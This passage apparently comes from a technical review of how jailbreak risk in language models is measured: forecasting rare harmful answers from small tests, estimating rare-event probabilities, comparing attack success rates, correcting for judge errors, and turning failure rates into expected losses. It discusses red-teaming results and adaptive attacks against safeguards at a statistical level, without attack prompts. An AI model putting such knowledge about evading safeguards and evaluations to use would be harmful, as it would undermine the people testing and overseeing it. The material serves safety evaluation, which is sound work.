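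The reason is that a is 0.16 for the first attack and 0.37 for the second. The first attack does very well on some goals and very badly on others, while the second has a modest chance of success on most. The formula from Feng and colleagues implies that risk grows more slowly when a is small, because N^−a then shrinks more slowly, although one passage in their paper says the opposite.

The ranking of target models can also change with the number of samples. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when they sampled only a few answers per request, but to more requests when they sampled about 1,000. A developer who compared the two models on a handful of answers per request would pick the one more likely to give a persistent user a harmful answer.

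### From one attacker to many users

The simple formula works with the average p if each attempt aims at a new goal, drawn at random, and any success counts, because every attempt then has the same overall chance of success. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, 50 attempts at 50 random goals have a 99.1% chance of at least one success, compared with 65.7% for 50 attempts at a single random goal.

A company that releases a model faces something like the first situation, with a huge number of different queries that may each occur only once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast its risk from a much smaller test. They start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. From this they define two main measures for n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

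worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, …, pₙ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the worst-query risk is 0.1% but the aggregate risk is 63%. A third measure, behaviour frequency, is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.

All three depend heavily on the riskiest queries, and a test of 1,000 queries probably contains none as risky as the worst in a million. SABER has the opposite problem because its forecasts depend on the goals with the lowest success probabilities.

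### The straight-line fit

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

s = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for p = 10⁻⁶, −2.22 for p = 10⁻⁴ and 0.37 for p = 0.5. Let S(s) be the share of queries with a score above s. For many distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of largest and smallest values) predicts that log S(s) becomes nearly a straight line when s is large:

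log S(s) = cs + d

The slope c is negative because fewer queries exceed a higher score. Jones and colleagues estimate c and d by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. (They call these constants a and b, which are unrelated to the a and b of the Beta distribution.)

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) is 1/n, so:

log(1/n) = cQ(n) + d

Q(n) = −(log n + d)/c

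The last line of the paper's derivation has log n − d instead of log n + d. This appears to be a mistake, because it doesn't follow from the previous line. Converting Q(n) back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The line through these two points has c = −5.68 and d = −19.5. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99% for the second probability instead of the correct 10⁻⁴. Extending the line gives the last three rows below.

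| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Let p be the highest chance of causing harm among n queries. Each tenfold increase in n divides −log p by the same number, here 1.5. If no query in a test of 1,000 had more than about a 0.01% chance of causing harm, we would therefore forecast that one query in a million has a 6.5% chance.

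### How well it predicted larger deployments

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. In most experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. Computing this chance takes only one run of the model, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in other words.

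As a baseline, they assumed the scores follow a normal distribution and fitted it to every query in the test. They call this the log-normal method. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Straight-line fit | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

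The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, in which the many ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail.

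In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17, partly because the probabilities were higher. With 100 answers, the smallest nonzero rate a tester can observe is 1%, so there is less room for errors of several powers of ten.

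None of these forecasts went beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking longer-range forecasts would have required too many queries. Nobody has shown that the line stays straight out to billions of queries.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Both forecasts need success rates that a tester can measure or compute. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied low probability estimation, which is estimating a probability when ordinary sampling would almost certainly show no failures. As with images, they estimate a failure probability, but over random text instead of randomly perturbed pictures.

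The experiments used transformers with one, two or four layers and inputs made of randomly drawn tokens. The model always chose its top-scoring next token, and the task was to estimate the probability that it would choose a particular rare token. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Measuring them took about 4.3 billion samples, but each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

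One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the altered distribution makes each failing input 500,000 times as likely, and 50 of 100 samples fail. Each failure then counts as 1/500,000, so the estimate is 50/(100 × 500,000), or one in a million. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered distribution can still produce every failing input. But the method needs some samples to fail, so it does badly where an attack would also find no failures.

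The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any inputs that produce the rare output. It fits a distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often values from that distribution would produce the output. The better of two versions splits each observed set of values into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. However, it assumes the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

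Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no such input, but treating the outputs as random would give a good estimate of that output's probability.

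Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the scoring rule is undefined for estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that allows zeros, along with a version of multi-level splitting that works on a model's internal values. Their method did best or tied for best when the rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When it penalized underestimates much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method did best, because it tends to overestimate.

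### Rare answers to a fixed request

Predicting one token from random text is very different from the failures that worry developers. Later work mostly keeps the request the same and estimates the probability that a randomly sampled answer is harmful, called the elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that is more likely to give harmful ones, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time at that rate. Their reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so they couldn't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000.

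In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) checked estimates of probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ by choosing events whose probabilities they could establish independently. They train the altered copy to make the event more likely, but limit how far it drifts from the original, because too much drift gives a few samples enormous weights and makes the estimate unstable. The easiest events to check were the appearances of particular tokens. For such events rarer than 10⁻⁷, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. On GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for these events typically fell within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. Yang and colleagues also tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores possible answers by repeatedly changing part of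 one. That method found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

Liu and colleagues estimate the risk without using an altered copy of the model. Their method pauses the model partway through writing many answers, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they appear to end in harm, and copies or drops answers so that each group has about the same number. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look likely to end in harm, so together they carry 1% of the total weight. If the method replaces them with 500 copies, each copy carries 0.002%, and if five of the copies end in harm, they add 0.01% to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average regardless of how the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes single estimates unreliable.

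These methods require access to the model's internals or its exact output probabilities, so outsiders often can't use them on commercial models. Yang and colleagues used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters because checking hundreds of rare events on larger ones would have taken too much computation.

### Independent tries, the same queries and an attacker who doesn't learn

SABER assumes that attempts at the same goal are independent. Failures with a shared cause break this assumption. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a software update has introduced a fault, and that the fault makes the model fail once in 10,000 tries. The average failure probability is one in a million, as in the opening example, but the chance of any failure in a million tries is now about 1% instead of 63%. The expected number of failures is still one, because the fault would cause about 100 failures if it were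 present. A service that blocks users after several suspicious requests also breaks the assumption, because it stops an attacker from making later attempts.

The forecasts also assume that the queries in use resemble those in the test. Feng and colleagues warn that a and b describe one set of goals with one attack, target model and judge, and may change if any of these does. Even the wording of a request can matter. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 with the riskiest rewording. The smaller estimate is too low to check by ordinary sampling, but testing only the original wording would have made the request look safe.

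Angell and colleagues respond by estimating the risk of many queries at once. They used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst-query risk among the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence that the method works for more queries of the same kind, but only weak evidence about requests on new subjects.

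Attackers who learn from failed attempts are the most serious problem for forecasts. Jones and colleagues restrict their forecasts to attackers who don't adapt, and SABER keeps each goal's success probability fixed after every failure. If an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success and learns enough from each failure to add another 0.1 percentage points, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 73%, compared with 5% if the probability stays at 0.1%. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they attacked by adapting to each one, and no curve fitted to the original attacks would have predicted that.

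## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Suppose a new attack on a language model succeeds on 65% of harmful requests and an older one on 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that numbers like these often give no good reason to think the new attack is better, however large the samples are. Their argument has five steps:

1. As a description, 65% is simply more than 40%. It covers only the attacks that the testers ran, on one configuration of one system, with one judge.
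2. Anyone who concludes that an attack is stronger, or that a system is safer, is making a claim about cases outside the test. For that purpose, the success rate is an estimate of the probability of success in some wider population.
3. This probability depends on the threat model (the success criteria, the distribution of goals and the attacker's conditions) and on the rule for turning several attempts at one goal into a single verdict.
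4. Two success rates can support a conclusion only if the two underlying probabilities would support it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conceptual coherence.
5. Each rate also has to measure its own probability accurately, which they call measurement validity.

They compare this to a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the standard one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better. Enrolling more patients wouldn't fix the comparison, and neither would adding confidence intervals, which account only for sampling error.

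### Different rules for counting success

The attack success rate usually counts goals rather than attacks, and researchers differ in how many answers they allow for each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on Llama 2 13B. For the first attack, Huang and colleagues collected 392 answers for each goal, and a scoring model picked the one to be judged. For the second, they collected a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

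Huang and colleagues also concluded that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. One is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests, drawing 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with temperature.

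An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of the 100 requests always produce a harmful answer and the other 80 never do. The average success rate is 20%, and so is the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts. At a higher temperature, the 20 requests succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time. The average success rate is still 20%, but about 94% of requests now produce at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts.

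Chouldechova and colleagues also found that the success rate was only modestly lower when a separate scoring model picked the answer than when the final judge assessed all the answers.

An attack can also look better than it is when it gets more attempts than the baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, with about 50 attempts at each goal, against a baseline of unmodified requests with one attempt each. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time, the best attack 88%, and most attacks less than 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts as well, at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best attack helped, but most of the attacks apparently had no advantage over repeating the unmodified request.

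Two scores with the same name may not be comparable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* lists results for 81 models that received 400 harmful requests directly, whereas the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its requests and uses a different judge. Scores also depend on how the system is configured. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants of one OpenAI model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). On one benchmark, an early variant without the separate safety classifiers rarely refused, while every variant with the full safeguards refused every request.

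### Goals that are not harmful

Even when a test has a clear counting rule, a high attack success rate is poor evidence that a model is unsafe if many of the requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to violate the usage policies of AI companies. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the requests without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, might violate it for seven, and clearly would not for two.

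### How judge errors change the rate

Let t be the true success rate, c the share of true successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. On average, the measured rate is:

measured rate = c × t + f × (1 − t)

If 2% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of successes but counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%. Almost three-quarters of the reported successes are actually failures. A defence that halves the true rate to 1% would lower the measured rate only from 6.7% to about 5.9%.

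Repeated attempts make the judge's false positives a bigger problem. Suppose the judge mistakes 5% of failed attempts for successes. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at a goal and all of them fail, the chance that the judge reports at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%, assuming its errors are independent. But a judge that misreads one reply may well misread similar replies to the same request, which would lower the figure. In the extreme case, where the judge gets either all 100 replies right or all 100 wrong, the chance is only 5%.

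A tester who knows c and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

t = (measured rate − f)/(c − f)

This recovers the 2% from the measured 6.7%, but only if f, the judge's false alarm rate, is accurate. If the tester assumes 5% but the judge flags 6% of failed attacks as successes, the estimate is 3.2%. If the judge flags 4%, the estimate is 0.8%. For a model that attackers rarely break, testers therefore need to know the false alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

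Judge errors can also produce different measured attack success rates for two equally safe systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each system succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge recognizes 76% of successful attacks on the first system and miscounts 16% of failed attacks as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Knowing the judge's overall accuracy on each system would not reveal this difference in its errors.

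Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often flagged a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. Some attacks also tend to produce confused replies that judges wrongly flag as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack.

### How often judges are wrong

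*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measures judge error by comparing four judges' verdicts on the same 596 replies with the majority view of three people. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were general chat models instructed to grade the replies. The last two columns below are calculated from the precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful) that Gao reports for each judge and the reported share of harmful replies it caught.

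| Judge | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 1% | 3% |
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |

Changing only the judge moves the success rate from 3% to 53%. The three chat models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models may do much better.

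Gao suggests correcting a measured rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. The classifier's precision is 83.5%, so the correction turns 53% into 44%, close to the human figure. But precision depends on how common successes are. If only 2% of attacks truly succeeded, the classifier's measured rate would be about 18%, and the correction would only lower it to 15%. The formula for t above avoids this error because it uses c and f, which don't depend directly on how common successes are.

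In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four models under several attacks. The human labelers agreed with the judge on 1,437 replies, or 22%. The paper gives this share as 78%, but its own counts show that it swapped the percentages for agreement and disagreement. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and most did little better than chance. These were hard cases because the selection left out nearly all plain refusals, which are probably much easier to judge.

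Correcting for these errors can reverse a ranking of attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after correction. That attack made up to 10,000 attempts at each request, which gave the judge many chances to mistake a failure for a success. Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem, because for some requests almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer. A reply's tone can also affect judgments. The paper cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

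*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) reports automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, based on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco later extended the study to Fable 5.1. A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and five models from different companies then reviewed each one. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five agreed. Across all three models, 3,217 of the 6,840 apparent successes (47%) met this standard. For the original two, the share was about 37%.

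The share of flagged attempts that survived review ranged from 15.5% to 93.8%, depending on the attack and the model. For Opus 4.8, the figures imply that the scoring model flagged about 49% of attempts as successful for one attack and about 16% for another. After review, the success rates were 7.7% and 8.5%. The two attacks did not cover all the same requests, but without review the first would have looked about three times as successful as the second.

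Franco's review used five language models as reviewers, and people have not checked their verdicts on a large scale. The share of apparent successes that each model confirmed ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. The review also can't identify successes that the scoring model missed.

### Two public measures in December 2026

The research organisation GovAI, in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, finds no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments. Several organisations nevertheless publish comparisons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how well models resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Each score is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, so lower is better. The tracker covers 54 models on these tests, including three from November 2026:

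| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Scores in the same column share a benchmark and a counting rule, so they support the conclusion that Gemini 4 Neon is easier to break in one attempt than GPT-6.2 Astra, if the judge is about equally accurate on both. The difference between the two OpenAI models is less certain. If Gray Swan had made 1,000 independent attempts on each model, chance could easily explain a gap of 0.9 percentage points on the chemical test, but not one of 4.3. The tracker's home page lists the scores without error bars or judge error rates. A judge that wrongly counted 1.4% of failed attacks as successes would give a model a score of 1.4% even if no attack had worked.

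The two columns don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards are weaker than its chemical ones, because the biological requests may be easier to get answered. The scores also aren't directly comparable with the results of Gray Swan's public competitions, which count breaks per message from human participants. The competition results themselves depend heavily on the unit of counting. Participants broke a model in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) did so at least once.

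The Safety Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis instead combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to refusals (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Without the second share, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The index draws on five evaluations, including one that the company designed to test whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

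Because the index is an average, two models with the same score can present very different risks. Suppose refusals count twice as much as answers. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores (2 × 99 + 60)/3 = 86. A model that refuses 86% of harmful requests and answers 86% of harmless ones also scores 86, but it answers 14 times as many harmful requests as the first. The index can help a buyer who wants a balance between safety and usefulness, but it doesn't estimate an attacker's chance of success.

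Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. It does this to imitate a motivated attacker, who can run an open-weight model without added protection. The scores therefore compare what such an attacker would face, but they don't show whether a closed model would still refuse more often than an open-weight one if its filters were removed. Other leaderboards measure different quantities, such as the attacker's cost in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

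### When rough measurements can still rank systems

Someone choosing between two systems may not need accurate success rates, only the right order. Chouldechova and colleagues present conceptual coherence and measurement validity as jointly sufficient for a meaningful comparison, and a ranking can survive some loss of validity. If the judge has the same c and f on systems A and B, the expected difference between their measured rates is:

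(c − f) × (true rate of A − true rate of B)

As long as the judge flags successes more often than failures, the system with the higher true rate also gets the higher measured rate on average. With the judge from the earlier example, true rates of 2% and 4% become 6.7% and 8.4%. Both measured rates are more than double the true ones, but their order is correct, and repeating the test makes it less likely that chance will reverse it.

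Measured attack success rates can rank two systems wrongly when the judge's errors differ between them. Suppose the judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks on both systems, but counts 5% of failed attacks on system A as successes and 2.5% on system B. A's true rate of 2% would then be measured as 6.7%, and B's true rate of 4% as 6.0%. Repeating the test would make this wrong ranking look more certain. A large gap between the true rates is less likely to be reversed. With true rates of 2% and 30%, B would still measure higher even if the judge counted 20% of failed attacks on A as successes and none on B.

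Testers can check how much a ranking depends on the judge by changing the standard for success. Franco did this for the two attacks that all three Claude models faced, with 15,652 attempts on each model.

| Reviewers who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
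| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate under every standard, but whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 has the lower rate depends on the standard. Franco also used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so the differences between its rates and those of the other two models reflect a change of attacker as well as a change of target.

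Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Fable 5 returned text in only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that returned text, one of the two attacks succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. The other still succeeded much less often on Fable 5, at 0.7% compared with 3.1%. Getting no text is as much of a failure for an attacker as getting a refusal, so the success rates across all attempts are the right ones to use when comparing an attacker's chances. A researcher who wants to know how each model behaves when it replies needs the rates among attempts that returned text.

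A fixed test can also reveal changes in a single system. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), testers repeatedly gave models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores stayed flat, so chance probably doesn't explain why one Anthropic model's rate of answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

A fixed set of attacks ranks models only against those attacks, and developers may train their models to resist them. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data. A test can also become so easy that it no longer separates the best models, and Stanford AIMS Lab already marks its version of HarmBench as saturated. Even a reliable ranking may hold only for the number of attempts in the test, since the order can reverse when attackers make more attempts.

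## How is a failure rate turned into an estimate of risk?

A failure rate is only one factor in risk. The expected harm from attacks on a model also depends on how many attacks people attempt, how often a successful one leads to harm, and how much damage it does:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × chance of success × chance that a success causes harm × size of the loss

Suppose people try to misuse a model 50 times a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards, which is close to the per-attempt rates that Gray Swan reports for the best-protected recent models. On average, one attempt a year succeeds. If each success has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss, the expected loss is $1 million a year.

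The loss in any single year is never equal to that average. It is zero in about 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. An insurer covering hundreds of such models could budget for the average, but a company that would go bankrupt from one such loss also has to consider the 1% chance of it happening each year.

### How the uncertainties multiply

Testers can measure the chance of success, but the number of attempts and the chance of harm are usually guesses. Suppose each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

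| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that a success causes harm | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Size of the loss | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss per year | $10,000 | $1 million | $100 million |

The highest of the three losses is 10,000 times the lowest, and a better estimate of the success rate would not change that ratio. If a more careful test put the rate at 1% instead of 2%, all three losses would halve.

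The extremes occur only if both guesses are wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo loss model allows for this by drawing a value for each uncertain quantity from a distribution of plausible values, calculating the loss, and repeating the process many thousands of times. Suppose the ranges in the table each have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the two errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. Then 90% of the simulated expected losses lie between about $39,000 and $26 million. Their average is about $7 million, seven times the central estimate, because an error of a factor of ten adds $9 million in one direction and removes only $0.9 million in the other. Multiplying the best guesses can therefore greatly underestimate the expected loss, even if each guess is as likely to be too high as too low.

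### Weighting attacks by how often they occur

Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, proposed a way to put attacks and ordinary disturbances on the same scale. They define the risk of using a model f as its average loss over both inputs x and perturbations d:

risk = E[L(f(x + d))]

L is the damage caused by the model's output. In a self-driving car, for example, overlooking a pedestrian on the road would count for more than overlooking one away from it. Each perturbation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial risk is the special case in which the worst perturbation always occurs.

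To estimate this risk, the tester divides the environment into scenarios, measures the average loss in each, and takes a weighted average of the results. Schwerdtner and colleagues call the loss in a single scenario a key risk indicator. They store the loss for every combination of input and perturbation, so a tester can change the weights without running the model again.

Their main example is a car in a city where fog and rain are common and there is a 0.1% chance that someone has altered a street sign to fool the model. The table extends this example with invented losses for two models.

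| Scenario | Weight | Loss, model A | Loss, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 80% | $1 | $2 |
| Fog or rain | 19.9% | $4 | $5 |
| Altered sign | 0.1% | $500 | $100 |
| Weighted total | 100% | $2.10 | $2.70 |

Model A has the lower risk, even though an attack on it does five times as much damage. If altered signs made up 1% of cases instead, and fog or rain 19%, the totals would be $6.56 for model A and $3.55 for model B. The two models have equal risk when altered signs make up about 0.25% of cases, so the choice between them depends on how common altered signs are, which is very hard to estimate.

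Fixed weights also work better for weather than for attacks. People may alter more signs once they learn that it works, whereas the frequency of rain doesn't depend on how well a manufacturer's model handles it.

### Attacks that somebody notices

An attack may fool a model and still do no damage because a person spots it in time. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, include this in their estimate. They define operational risk as the probability of damage times the size of the damage, and split the probability in two:

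P(damage) = P(the attack succeeds) × P(nobody notices, given that it succeeds)

One example is a filter that stops people from uploading copyrighted pictures. The attacker can check whether an altered picture passes the filter, but can't ask the human moderators whether they would notice the change. The attacker therefore runs several attacks on each picture and uses the smallest perturbation that gets past the filter, assuming that smaller changes are harder to spot. Let u(s) be the probability that a perturbation of size s goes unnoticed. The estimated risk is the average of u(s) over all the pictures, with zero for any picture on which every attack failed.

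Suppose the smallest successful changes to three pictures are 2, 6 and 12 brightness steps, and no attack works on a fourth. If people miss changes of these sizes 90%, 60% and 10% of the time, the estimated probability of damage is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 40%. A test with a limit of 8 steps would give an attack success rate of 50%, because it counts the first two pictures fully and the other two not at all.

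Klemenc and Trittenbach prove that the estimate is correct on average and approaches the true value as the sample grows, but only for the attacks in the test. A stronger attack would find smaller perturbations, which people would miss more often, so the estimate is probably too low for a more capable attacker. They also assume that the damage is always the same size, and that how noticeable a perturbation is depends on its size and not on which model it was made for. The second assumption lets the tester measure u once for an application and reuse it for every model, but two perturbations of the same size can look very different.

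They tried the method on four CIFAR-10 models, using 200 images and three kinds of attack with eight settings each.

| Model | Estimated probability of damage | Success rate at 2/255 | Success rate at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.76 | 70% | 100% |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 16% | 48% |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 20% | 42% |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 13% | 33% |

Engstrom-Robust is safer by one success rate, and Rice-Overfit is safer by the other. Klemenc and Trittenbach present a single ranking that doesn't require choosing a limit as an advantage of their method. But a difference of 0.01 on 200 images is too small to show which model is safer.

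The values in the first column also aren't probabilities of damage. Klemenc and Trittenbach had no human detector, so they set u(s) to the average share of images on which the four models withstood changes of size s. In effect, each model's score is the chance that an attack on it needs a smaller change than an attack on a randomly chosen model and image from the same comparison. Such scores average about one half for any group of models, good or bad, if the attacks eventually succeed and ties are rare, and these four average 0.49. The scores can rank the models against each other, but multiplying 0.33 by the cost of an accident would give a meaningless number.

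### What an attack costs in computation

These methods don't predict how many attacks people will attempt, which depends partly on how much work a successful attack takes. A cryptographic system's work factor is the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. They point out that a model that fails on the first attempt and one that fails on the tenth both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts.

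They measure the computation an attack uses in arithmetic operations. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and calculating a gradient takes about another 4NL. They plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation used per request, for each number of attempts from one to ten. They use this risk-compute curve to find the computation at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests. The table gives this figure in trillions of operations (TFLOPs) for three automated attacks on the HarmBench requests. "Not reached" means that fewer than half had succeeded after ten attempts.

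| Model | Gradient-based attack | Rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| After training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| After further training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
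| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Tulu 3 was hardest to break after the first stage of training, and each later stage made all three attacks cheaper. A developer who tested only the finished model would have missed this. Extra safety training for Qwen3 raised the cost of the two cheaper attacks by 43% and 16%, but afterwards the gradient-based attack succeeded on at least half of the requests, which it had failed to do before. For a single model, the cost of an attack also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm.

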